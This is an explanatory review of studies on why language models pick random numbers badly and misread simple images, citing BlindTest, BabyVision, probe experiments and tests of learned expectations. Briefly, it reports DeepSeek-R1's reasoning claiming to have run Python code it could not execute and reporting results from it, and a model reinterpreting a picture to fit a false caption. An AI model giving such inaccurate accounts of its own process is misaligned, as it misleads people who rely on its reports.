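A request for a random number doesn't state the odds. Jang and colleagues ran tests that did, but GPT-4o's scores for the possible answers were so far apart that the less likely ones had almost no chance. When the prompt gave A a 70% chance and B 30%, the model answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. The model evidently used the stated odds only to find the likelier answer. The instruction made the choice more one-sided by widening the gap between the scores of A and B from 6.5 to 14.75.

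GPT-4o could state the probabilities accurately when asked to write them down, missing the requested distribution by only 0.03 on the scale that Ansari used. Its single draws missed by an average of 0.52 across five tasks. The model therefore can't have failed because it misunderstood the request.

Having the model work through a procedure for drawing at random didn't help either. In one version, GPT-4o had to write down a random number u between 0 and 1 and then answer A if u was below 0.7. It applied the rule correctly, but its values of u ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so it answered A every time. In two harder tasks with five options, its final answer matched the option its u selected in only 37.5% and 20% of replies.

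Models trained to write long reasoning before answering have the same difficulty. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 and Gemini models for one draw per call and repeated each request 1,024 times. The draws clearly departed from both uniform distributions and the normal distribution (the bell curve), including those from Gemini 3 Pro. Switching the reasoning off didn't help. Without it, Qwen3-8B answered 42 every time it was asked for a number from 1 to 100.

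In another of their tests, the model plays a security guard who must inspect one of four servers, A to D, each with equal probability. An attacker who knows the guard's habits attacks the server that the guard inspects least often. The instruction includes the equal odds and the reason for them. With a fair draw, the attack would succeed 75% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose C in 70.0% of calls, B in 29.7%, A in 0.2% and D in 0.1%, so an attack on D would succeed 99.9% of the time.

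A model's reasoning text can be misleading about how it arrives at a number. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, read the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model. In more than 60% of the texts, the model suggested using a random-number function in Python, and in many of these it went on to report a result, although it could not run code. In others, it used an invented birthday or phone number. In some calls, it took several minutes and went through as many as 40 candidates, and its final answer often differed from the number it had settled on in its reasoning.

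### A thousand numbers in one reply, or one at a time

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked models for 1,000 random numbers both in a single reply and through 1,000 separate calls for one number each. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 15 probability distributions, including a weighted coin, the normal distribution and some in which extreme values are common. A set of numbers passed if a statistical test found no clear difference from the requested distribution, with the threshold set so that a truly random source would pass about 99% of the time.

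| | 1,000 numbers in one reply | 1,000 separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 40% of distributions passed (GPT-4o) | 7% passed (Llama 4 Scout) |
| Median model | 7% passed | 0% passed |
| Models that passed none | 3 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

Llama 4 Scout's 7% pass rate comes from a single distribution, the weighted coin. A test on 1,000 numbers can detect fairly small errors, so a pass rate doesn't show how badly a model failed. Zhao and colleagues also measured the size of the errors. For numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, they calculated how far GPT-4o's answers would have to move, on average, to match the target. The distance was 0.02 for one long reply and 0.16 for separate calls. Answering 0.5 every time would give 0.25, so the error for separate calls was more than half that of a constant answer.

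Changing the temperature helped little. Zhao and colleagues tried four settings from 0.2 to 1.2 with GPT-4o and Gemma 3, and the separate calls passed only one of 120 tests. At 1.2, GPT-4o's long replies for three of the distributions were garbled and unusable. Gu and colleagues raised the temperature as high as 10 and still got no acceptable distribution, and more replies lost the required format as the temperature rose.

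### When earlier answers stay in the conversation

Language models spread their random numbers more evenly when they write them in one long reply than in separate calls, because the earlier numbers are in the input for each new one. Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, isolated this effect by repeating one question word for word. When they asked GPT-4o for a random digit from 0 to 9 in separate conversations, it answered 7 about 70% of the time. When they asked 30 times in one conversation, with the earlier answers still in the input, each digit came up about 10% of the time. On random choices among four options, the share of the favourite option fell from 77% in separate conversations to 29% in a single one, close to the ideal 25%.

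Repeating a question doesn't make a model vary every kind of answer. When Vo and colleagues asked for a preference instead of a random choice, the favourite answer's share fell less, from 89% to 68%, and on easy factual questions the models kept giving the correct answer. Asking for randomness therefore has an effect, but only when the model can see its earlier answers.

Even when a model picks each number about equally often, the order may not be random. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the digits 0 to 9 about equally often if its input listed all its earlier draws, but it tended to avoid the digits it had just used. In some of the long replies, the sequence repeated every ten numbers. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 20 draws at a time and found almost the same order in every list. Its coin flips mostly alternated between heads and tails.

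Suppose a model gives each of the ten digits exactly once, in a random order, before starting again. Every digit has a 10% share, but the last digit in each round is certain. The average entropy is log₂(10!) / 10 ≈ 2.2 bits per digit, compared with 3.3 for independent, uniform draws. If the order is the same in every round, the entropy is zero once someone has seen the first ten digits. Such lists may be good enough for filling a table with the right proportions, but not for making choices that others must not be able to predict.

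### Getting the randomness from elsewhere

A language model can write code that calls a random-number function, and a separate program can run it. In tests by Gu and colleagues, Gemini models wrote suitable Python code, but the answers didn't vary properly. The code didn't set a seed, the starting number from which such a function calculates its results. The program that ran the code apparently used the same seed each time, so every call restarted the same sequence.

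Gemini 3 Pro's draws became reliable once the prompt included an instruction to use the current time as the seed. Gemini 2.5 didn't always write the necessary line of code. Even with that line, calls made at almost the same moment could start from similar seeds and again favour certain numbers.

A model can also write out the steps of a random number generator. Most computer-generated random numbers come from a fixed calculation. A toy version multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Starting from a seed of 7, it gives 6, 1, 8 and 11. Real generators use much larger numbers, but following their steps still takes careful arithmetic rather than a random choice. Gu and colleagues gave a model a generator's code with a different seed in each request and checked whether its answer matched the code's output.

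| Model | Correct digits from 0 to 9 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% |

The method failed for the normal distribution, which required a second random number and therefore multiplying very large numbers. It also needs a new seed from outside the model for every call. When Gu and colleagues let the models choose their own seeds, the models chose some more often than others, and the original problem returned. Writing out the arithmetic also takes extra computation, far too much, in their view, for a system that needs many draws.

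Giving the model a random number to convert into a choice takes less work. In one example, Qwen3-32B received 0.6394 and a list of seven colours. It multiplied 0.6394 by 7 to get about 4.48, rounded down to 4 and, counting from zero, chose the fifth colour, purple. When given a random number this way, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the statistical test for digits, and those with at least 8 billion also passed the test for the normal distribution.

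All these remedies leave the model's biases unchanged and use the model for arithmetic or for writing code. For systems that need many draws, Gu and colleagues suggest a separate random-number tool that stores its position in the sequence between calls. Jang and colleagues got good results by having GPT-4o output the probabilities once and using ordinary software to make all the draws, but this requires someone to know in advance that the task calls for a random choice.

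### Where the preferences come from

Studies have found that people favour many of the same numbers. Ansari cites surveys in which 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a number between 0 and 9. Coronado-Blázquez cites an online poll of 200,000 participants, who favoured numbers such as 37, 73 and 77 and seldom chose multiples of 10. The number 42 is famous as the answer to the meaning of life in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Human-written text contains these habits, and a model could pick them up by learning to predict it.

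The language of the request also matters, which fits this explanation. Coronado-Blázquez made 75,600 calls to six models in seven languages. For a number from 1 to 10 at a temperature of 2, 7 made up 100% of Gemini 2.0's answers in English, 92% in Hindi, 80% in Russian, 57% in French, 54% in Spanish and 34% in Japanese. The most common answer sometimes changed too. For the range 1 to 5, Gemini 2.0 mostly answered 1 in Japanese, while the models' most common answer was usually 3. Coronado-Blázquez attributes such differences to the training text in each language but didn't examine that text. A translated request may also differ from the original in more than its language.

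Copying people's habits can't explain how strong the preferences are. A model that reproduced the survey results would answer 7 in about 28% of separate calls, but GPT-4o did so in 70% for the same range of digits. Different models also favour different numbers, and some preferences don't involve numbers. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random choice from "left, right, up, down, fire", the model favoured "up". After they moved "up" and "down" to the front, it favoured "left" and "right", so position in the list seems to have mattered more than the word.

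Later training explains much of the difference in strength. Developers first train a base model to predict text and then train it further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Ansari compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and the tuned version's choices were less even in every case. Gemma-3-4B's distance from an even spread over the numbers 1 to 30 rose from 0.135 before this training to 0.966 after it. Gu and colleagues saw the same change in the probabilities of digits. In the base version of Qwen3-8B, every digit had a probability between 5% and 14%, while in the tuned version two digits together had 97% of the probability.

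Instruction tuning also changes which numbers a model avoids. The base models Ansari tested gave the first and last numbers of a range less often than other numbers, but gave multiples of 10 about as often as chance would predict. The tuned models almost never gave the first or last number and largely avoided multiples of 10. This makes them more like the participants in the online poll than the base models are, which is hard to explain if models avoid these numbers only because they learned to predict text.

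Base models usually need a different prompt from tuned models, with a few worked examples, which weakens comparisons between the two. Jang and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the prompt the same and changing only the weights. They took the difference between the weights of a base model and those of its tuned version, then added varying amounts of it to the base model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average distance from the requested distributions was 0.20 with none of the difference added, 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125%. Additional training alone wasn't enough to cause this change, since a version of the same base model with much more training on code, but no instruction tuning, was slightly better at following the requested odds.

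The goals of the two kinds of training suggest a reason. Let q(n) be how often the number n follows a certain request in the training text, and p(n) the probability that the model gives it. Training on text minimises −Σ q(n) log p(n), which is lowest when p(n) = q(n), so the model does best by matching the text's frequencies. Training with rewards gives each reply a score r(n) and maximises the average score, Σ p(n) r(n). In this simple form, the best strategy is to put all the probability on the reply with the highest score, however small its lead. If all numbers score the same, an even spread does no better than any other. Jang and colleagues likewise argue that rewarding single answers favours repetition, and propose scoring groups of replies instead.

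Rewards can't be the only cause of the unevenness. In OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training, the average distance rose from 0.24 to 0.32 after training on example replies, before any training on preferences or rewards. It then rose to 0.41 after training on comparisons between replies and to 0.44 after training with rewards for correct answers. Each stage builds on the one before, so these figures show when the unevenness grew but not how much each method would cause by itself.

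Without memory between separate calls, a model can't compensate for its preferences the way GPT-4o did in the experiment by Vo and colleagues. But the lack of memory doesn't create a preference for 42. A die has no memory either, and it still gives fair results because its odds are equal on every throw. The most plausible account combines all three explanations: human habits supply many of the favourites, later training greatly strengthens them, and separate calls repeat the same uneven probabilities.

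### Whether the behaviour is a mistake

A model that answers 42 when asked once for a number between 1 and 100 has given a valid answer. It could be doing what its training taught it, which is to respond as a person might, and people don't choose numbers evenly either. Huang and Liu similarly point out that any number in the range satisfies a request to choose one, while the request may not require every number to be equally likely.

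This defence works best for a single, casual request. It is weaker for repeated calls, because a faithful imitation of people would give answers that vary much as people's do, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same number 200 times. The defence also doesn't cover requests that state the odds. GPT-4o could write down a 70/30 split correctly but still answered A every time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never inspected two of the four servers despite an instruction to treat them equally. No single reply in either test was wrong, so checking answers one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

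## The view that models lose detail when they take in an image

Picking a random number involves no image, so failures on images may have a separate cause. The most direct proposal is that the model loses visual detail while it takes in the image. According to this view, the visual encoder turns an image into features that are good for describing it, such as the kind of object, its colour and the setting. A description seldom depends on an exact position, the shape of an outline or whether a line continues past a crossing, so the features preserve these details poorly. The language model therefore lacks the information it needs before it starts to reason.

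The encoder has enough room for the detail in an image. In LLaVA-1.5, each patch enters the encoder as 588 pixel values and comes out as 1,024 numbers. Which details it keeps depends on what it learned to put into those numbers. That encoder, CLIP, learned by matching pictures to their captions, and few captions mention whether two shapes are touching or three pixels apart.

Supporters of the view place the loss at different points. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) argued that encoders trained mostly on natural images may not capture the exact size and position of a plain shape, details that even people find hard to put into words. They also blamed "late fusion", a design in which the encoder processes the picture before the model takes the question into account, so the encoder can't prioritize the part of the picture that the question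 is about.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *BabyVision* that models translate a picture into language representations before reasoning about it, and lose anything language can't express faithfully. A model would keep "a red car on a road", for example, but lose the precise curve of an edge. They call this a "verbalization bottleneck".

### BlindTest

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues built BlindTest, a set of seven tasks with simple shapes, and used it to test four leading models of the time: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They generated new pictures for the tasks, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

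| Task | Guessing | Average of four models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count how many times two lines cross | 33% | 57% | 75% |
| Say whether two circles touch or overlap | 50% | 87% | 91% |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 6% | 79% | 88% |
| Count overlapping circles | 20% | 39% | 66% |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20% | 31% | 78% |
| Count nested squares | 25% | 75% | 92% |
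| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 5% | 47% | 74% |
| Count the coloured paths between two stations | 33% | 49% | 58% |
| Average | 24% | 58% | 78% |

The circles and pentagons belong to one task, but the average counts them separately. For people, the researchers expected a score of 100%.

Errors were most common when shapes were close together. GPT-4o was right only 18% of the time when the gap between two circles was 5% of their diameter, compared with 96% when the gap was half a diameter. Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-4o must usually have answered that the nearby circles touched. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer that they didn't. It was right every time the gap was at least 15% of the diameter, but only 64% of the time when the circles overlapped by 5%. The two models seem to have defaulted to different answers in the close cases.

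The results were similar when models had to name the circled letter in a word. All four models could spell out the whole word, but when they got the circled letter wrong, they often named one next to it. Putting three extra spaces between the letters raised accuracy by 13 percentage points for GPT-4o and 21 for Claude 3 Sonnet. Moving the overlapping shapes apart raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 66% to 100% on circles and from 78% to 100% on pentagons, so the model evidently understood the question and could count that many shapes.

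Adding words to a grid also helped. GPT-4o counted the rows and columns correctly in 26% of empty grids and 53% of grids with a random word in each cell. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggest that models are more familiar with tables that contain text. The result also fits the idea that features preserve what is easy to name, because a word gives a cell content beyond its position.

Lost detail doesn't explain every error in BlindTest. All four models counted five overlapping circles correctly at least 83% of the time. With six circles, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. When it miscounted more than five circles, it answered "5" 99.74% of the time, which the researchers attribute to the five rings of the Olympic logo. Unclear outlines should produce a range of wrong counts.

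In a later version of the paper, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues added Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 72.75%. A version of the model that writes out its reasoning before answering scored 71.59%. Both did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### What the encoder keeps

The later version also tested whether the encoder loses the necessary detail, and the results contradict the original explanation. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues used the encoders of two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B and Phi-3.5-Vision. An encoder produces a list of numbers for each patch of a picture, and they averaged these lists over all the patches. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to answer the question from that average alone. They used 11,100 pictures of two circles and 6,300 of two lines, and kept some of each for the final test.

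| | Two circles | Line crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 99.8% and 100% | 99.5% and 100% |
| Probe after the connector | 99.7% and 100% | 99.6% and 100% |
| The complete models | 73% and 84% | 33% and 38% |

The complete models did little better than guessing on line crossings, although a simple classifier could find the answer with almost perfect accuracy from the same numbers the language model received. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues concluded that the language model fails to decode the information. The result also weakens the argument about late fusion, since the encoder captured the information needed to answer these two questions without receiving either one.

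A probe's task is easier than a language model's. The probe learns from thousands of examples of a single question, whereas the language model has to find the right information for any question a user might ask. The encoder's output can therefore contain information in a form that the language model never learned to use. The probes also covered only two tasks, which the researchers describe as arguably the simplest in BlindTest, so the results don't show whether the encoder preserves enough detail to follow a winding path or identify a circled letter.

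On the circled-letter task, the 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision did much better than the 0.5-billion-parameter version. Both use the same kind of encoder, so this is indirect evidence that the smaller version's language model limited its performance.

Zhang and colleagues showed with coloured grids that encoders lose some detail. But an encoder can blur an eight-pixel cell and still record whether two large circles touch. A wrong answer alone isn't enough to identify which stage failed.

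### BabyVision

BlindTest's pictures are artificial, and its tasks cover a narrow range of skills. Chen and colleagues at UniPat AI, Peking University and other institutions published a broader test in January 2026. They chose the skills from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, then collected about 4,000 candidate pictures from the internet. They left out pictures that required much reading or cultural knowledge. Two experts had to agree on the answer to each question.

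The finished test has 388 questions, each with its own picture, in 22 types and four groups:

- **Fine discrimination** (eight types) includes finding the one figure that differs from the rest and matching an object to its shadow.
- **Visual tracking** (five types) includes following a line through a tangle and finding the way through a maze.
- **Spatial perception** (five types) includes counting stacked blocks, some of them hidden, and imagining how a folded sheet of paper will look.
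- **Pattern recognition** (four types) includes working out how a figure rotates or reflects from one picture to the next.

About a third of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest require the model to supply the answer. Models ran at their highest reasoning setting if they had one, and the scores are averages over three runs. Sixteen adults with at least a bachelor's degree also took the full test.

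| Group | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine discrimination | 92.3% | 46.2% | 27.3% | 23.3% | 14.3% |
| Visual tracking | 94.6% | 43.4% | 34.9% | 16.9% | 13.7% |
| Spatial perception | 94.7% | 53.7% | 35.2% | 20.9% | 12.8% |
| Pattern recognition | 97.8% | 53.9% | 54.9% | 29.4% | 17.0% |
| All questions | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% | 22.2% | 14.2% |

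The lowest scores are not far above guessing. If every multiple-choice question had four options, a model that guessed on those and got everything else wrong would score about 9%. Not all of BabyVision's tasks are trivial, since adults got only 80% right when looking for identical figures and 78% when unfolding a cube. The contrast between adults and models was much clearer in counting hidden blocks, which adults did correctly every time and no model did correctly more than about 21% of the time.

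The comparison with children is less precise. Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the questions to 80 children from one school, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 percentage points, or four questions, below the six-year-olds.

Chen and colleagues identify four kinds of failure and illustrate each with an answer from Gemini 3 Pro Preview:

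- **Loss of fine detail.** The model had to choose the piece that fitted a gap in a hexagonal structure. It described the pieces in words, such as a "shoulder" or a narrow "neck", and missed the exact outline.
- **Loss of a line's identity.** Three lines led from pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. The model switched lines at crossings and swapped two of the bins.
- **Failure of spatial imagination.** Asked how a block structure would look from one side, the model listed the heights of the columns and ignored which parts hid others.
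- **Failure to find the pattern.** In a series of coloured octagons, the model followed where one colour went instead of how the whole figure changed.

They attribute all four to the verbalization bottleneck, but their evidence is mostly the text of the models' reasoning. That text can be a poor guide to how a model reaches its answer, as DeepSeek-R1's accounts of how it chose random numbers showed. A model that describes an outline clumsily may have lost the outline before describing it, or may still have it but fail to use it.

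The visual tokens stay in the language model's input while it writes, so a vision-language model doesn't translate a picture into a written description and then discard the picture. The bottleneck is more plausibly a learned tendency of the language model to use mainly the visual information that helps with things that can be described in words. This explanation fits the probe results, unlike the idea that the encoder discards the detail.

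Chen and colleagues support this view with an experiment in which they trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on 1,400 similar questions, rewarding correct answers. Its score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, with gains of about six points in three of the groups, but its visual tracking score fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. They argue that this training mainly improves written reasoning, which helps least with following a line. The result fits their view, but it comes from one small model, and the drop in tracking amounts to about one question.

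Putting things into words is evidently not the only obstacle, because image-generating models also often fail when they can draw the answer. The researchers adapted 280 of the questions so that these models had to mark the solution on the picture. The best model, NanoBanana-Pro, solved 18.3%, and none of the three models tested solved a single maze or traced a single line correctly. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from the main test, which used different models and a different scoring method.

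### Recognising objects by their overall shape

Research on image classifiers suggests a more specific version of this view, that networks register local details but miss how they fit together. When Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) disrupted the overall shapes in pictures but kept the local features, people's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels. When they changed only local parts of the outline, people had no difficulty but the networks failed. *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models* describes these local changes as tiny serrations added to the edges of silhouettes. The networks had classified the smooth silhouettes correctly but scored below chance on the serrated ones.

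A much larger comparison appeared in the journal *iScience* in September 2026. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a Swiss news report, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories to separate visual clues. Some pictures became solid black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur. In a third kind, many small objects filled the picture, which kept the details inside each object but destroyed the usual outline. The networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette could identify the object. No network matched the human pattern across all the conditions.

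These weaknesses depend partly on training. Doshi (2025) found that standard object-recognition networks don't join separate edges into a continuous contour as people do, but that further training can teach them to. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* found that networks depend on texture much more than people do. The difference shrank when the pictures included shading and shadows, and shrank further after the networks were trained on pictures where texture wasn't a useful clue.

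A preference for texture also doesn't prove that a network has no information about shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) criticises tests in which texture and shape indicate different answers, because a network can use both. It proposes pairs of pictures that have the same local textures but a different arrangement of parts, so that each shows a different kind of object. A network passes only if it recognises the objects in both pictures.

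All this work concerns object-recognition networks, so it is more relevant to the encoder than to the complete vision-language model. It supports the claim that encoders favour local detail, but it can't show what a language model does with the encoder's output.

### Why a tiny shift could change the answer

Losing detail can't by itself make a model change its answer when a picture is shifted slightly. If the encoder discarded every difference between the picture and its shifted copy, the language model would receive the same numbers for both and give the same answer. For this view to explain the changed answers, the encoder must preserve the relevant detail only weakly, while its output still varies with irrelevant changes in local features.

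The patch grid could produce this combination. Suppose a 336-pixel picture shows two circles side by side, each 48 pixels wide, with a gap of 2.4 pixels (5% of each circle's width) between them. LLaVA-1.5 divides the picture into patches 14 pixels wide, so the narrowest part of the gap may lie within one column of patches or across two. A two-pixel sideways shift switches between these cases in 4 of every 14 possible positions, or 29%. If the encoder records the gap only faintly, the model may give "yes" and "no" similar scores, and a small change in the features could reverse the answer.

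If models lose detail when they take in an image, their answers should flip more often on questions that depend on fine detail. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that sideways shifts affected questions about counting and text more than twice as often as questions about the whole scene. That result is consistent with this view, as is the damage from mild glass blur.

The butterfly picture fits this view less well. The two monarch butterflies are large, easy to name and likely to appear in a caption, yet the probability of "yes" varied widely as the picture moved. Rewording the question also changed the answer while the picture stayed the same. In Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder doesn't receive the question, so it produced identical numbers for both wordings, and any detail it lost was missing both times. The difference must have arisen in the language model.

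The view doesn't explain failures that involve no image. For example, GPT-4o keeps answering 42 when asked for a random number, a task that doesn't use the image encoder. Supporters can reply that they only set out to explain visual errors, but they then need a second explanation for the random numbers. The probe results also suggest that some of the visual errors arise in the language model.

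## The view that models answer from learned expectations

The probes on circles and lines suggest that the necessary detail often reaches the language model, so the mistake may lie in how the language model uses it. On this second view, the language model gives the answer that usually goes with such a picture or question, and the image has too little influence to correct it. Dogs have four legs in nearly every text and photograph in the training data, so "4" starts out as the likely answer to a question about a dog's legs. Many papers call this kind of learned expectation a prior.

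To make the view more precise, suppose a model chooses between "4" and "5" by adding the effects of its learned expectation and the picture. Let E be the amount by which the expectation raises the score for "4" relative to "5", and V the amount by which the picture raises the score for "5" relative to "4". The score for "4" minus the score for "5" is then E − V, and the softmax formula for two answers converts this difference into the probability of "4".

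If four-legged dogs outnumber five-legged ones in the training data by 10,000 to 1, E is ln 10,000, or about 9.2. If the picture favours five legs by 1,000 to 1, V is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The gap is 2.3, so the probability of "4" is 91%.

Anyone who thought five-legged dogs were that rare and found the picture only that convincing should also answer "4". Favoring the usual answer is reasonable when a picture is unclear, but it is a fault when the picture is clear and V is still small.

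### Familiar subjects with one detail changed

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, tested this with 1,392 images, most of which show a well-known subject with a countable detail altered. For the animals, they had an image generator draw each species from the side and then add a leg, with four attempts per animal. They also used generators for the logos, and used code to draw the flags, boards, illusions and grids. People checked the results and rejected poor or debatable pictures. The generators were also biased toward familiar versions. When asked for an Audi with five rings, Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew the usual four.

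The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. On 66 unaltered images, all five identified every subject and gave every count correctly. The table shows their average results on the altered images.

| Subject | Alteration | Images | Correct answers | Familiar answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
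| Animals | One leg added | 273 | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | Stripes, rings or similar parts added | 207 | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 120 | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 144 | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 84 | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 168 | 22.4% | 43.5% |
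| Optical illusions | Correct answer reversed | 198 | 23.7% | about 76% |

Vo and colleagues report that the models answered correctly 17.05% of the time overall and gave the familiar answer 75.70% of the time. Both averages include 198 unaltered illusions, for which the familiar answer is correct. On the six counting tasks alone, the models were right 11% of the time and gave the familiar answer 80% of the time, so familiar answers made up about 90% of their errors.

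Asking the models to double-check their answers raised overall accuracy by just 2.7 percentage points, and telling them to rely only on what is visible raised it by 1.9. When shown the original and altered animals side by side and asked whether both had the same number of legs, the models correctly answered "no" only 12% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

People who saw a picture of an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 94% of the time. When they saw it for only a fifth of a second, they were correct 50% of the time and gave the animal's usual number of legs 34% of the time, so people also lean on expectations when they have too little time to look.

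### Whether the expectation causes the error

A model that wrongly answers "4" may be relying on a learned expectation, or it may be failing to detect the extra leg. To test which, Vo and colleagues trained linear probes on the internal numbers of a small version of LLaVA-OneVision to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals. The probes were right 95% of the time on the encoder's output, 91% after the connector and 89% in the last layer of the language model. The complete model scored 50%, no better than guessing, and answered "4" for 99% of the five-legged animals.

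The probes may have succeeded partly by detecting traces of editing, since adding the extra leg took another round of image generation. Plain rectangles avoid that problem, and the probes still told four from five almost perfectly. But the complete model scored only 66% on the rectangles, where no count is more familiar than another. This small model evidently has trouble reporting a count even without a misleading expectation.

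Models gave the familiar answer less often when the subject was harder to recognise. When the researchers removed or changed the backgrounds, familiar answers fell from 76% to 35% of the five larger models' replies, and accuracy rose from 17% to 38%. Writing the subject's name above the picture lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. Resolution made little difference, with accuracy at 15% for pictures 384 pixels along the longer side and 18% for pictures three times as large.

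The background result also shows a limit of the view. Familiar answers fell by 41 points but correct ones rose by only 21, so other wrong answers increased from 7% to 27%. The gap was larger when the researchers tested o4-mini on the animals. They showed it two labelled examples, one with five legs, and warned it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Its familiar answers dropped from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8%. GPT-4.1 improved much more in the same test, from 10% to 61%. Removing the expectation was nearly enough for some pictures and models, but o4-mini still miscounted the legs most of the time.

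Larger models may have stronger expectations. The familiar answer made up 53% of replies from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 68% from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, whose accuracy was slightly lower. GPT-5, which the researchers added later, reached 31% accuracy, mainly because it counted 85% of the chess pictures correctly. It scored 5% on the animal pictures.

Two other studies found the same kind of error, but its frequency depended heavily on the pictures. *CounterCount* (2026) tested 16 models on synthetic images of subjects with normal and altered counts. Accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal images to 49.5% on the altered ones, and most of the wrong answers were the usual count. Redirecting the models' attention to the relevant part of the image moved their answers towards what it showed. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 gave the expected answer for 84.5% of altered counting pictures and the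 correct answer for 15.1%. For industrial pictures, the figures were 14.5% and 85.1%.

### Misleading captions

An expectation can also come from the prompt. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) chose a wrong option at random and put a caption suggesting it before the question. They tested five open models, all made by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with rewards for correct answers, on basic questions such as how many objects there were and where they were.

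The false captions substantially lowered accuracy, and adding a disclaimer that the caption might be wrong restored some of it. Correct captions raised accuracy, and adding the disclaimer lowered it. The models seem to have responded to how confident the caption sounded as well as to what the picture showed. They weren't simply undecided, because when they could answer "I'm not sure", they did so on average for at most 10% of the questions with false captions, and their accuracy didn't improve.

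Trusting a caption is often sensible, since most captions are true. The experiment therefore shows that text can outweigh a picture, much as text written on the image can, but not that the models' learned expectations are too strong. Training can reduce the text's influence, because after Zhao and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of questions with true captions, false captions and no captions, false captions lowered its accuracy only slightly. Four commercial models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also lost less accuracy than the open ones. They often detected the conflict but didn't always go by the picture, and one reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket" to fit the caption.

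### Accuracy without the image

Removing the image altogether shows how far a model can get on the question alone. Saxena and colleagues define

visual gain = accuracy with the image − accuracy with the image removed.

On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 88.4% with images and about 40% without, a gain of 48.2 points. On MMMU-Pro, it scored 31.5% with images and 24.4% without, a gain of only 7.1 points. MMMU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would give about 10%. The text alone therefore helped considerably, either because the model had already learned about the subject or because the options contained clues.

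These figures show that the model does not generally ignore images. The visual gain is b − c, where b is the share of questions the model gets right only with the image and c is the share it gets right only without it. Since c cannot be negative, the image must have turned a wrong answer into a right one on at least 48.2% of the MMBench questions.

The 40% is harder to interpret. It shows that the model can answer those questions without a picture, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the picture when it has one. A small gain from adding the image is also ambiguous, because the question may not need the image or the model may be unable to interpret something in it.

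A large visual gain can also hide a reliance on expectations. A model can't determine how many legs "this animal" has without a picture. Given a photograph of an ordinary dog, it can recognise the dog and answer correctly from the learned association between dogs and four legs. The visual gain is then high even though the model never counted the legs. Only a picture of an animal with an unusual number of legs can distinguish counting from recognition.

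### Blurring the part that matters

Instead of removing the whole image, Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred only the region relevant to the question. For a question about a spoon, software found the spoon and blurred it. Zhang then compared the model's probabilities for the next piece of text before and after, using

D = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i),

where p_i is the probability of option i with the original image and q_i its probability with the blurred one. D is zero if nothing changes. Zhang counted a model as insensitive on a picture if D was below 0.05. That threshold allows some movement: if "yes" falls from 90% to 80% and "no" rises to match, D is only 0.037.

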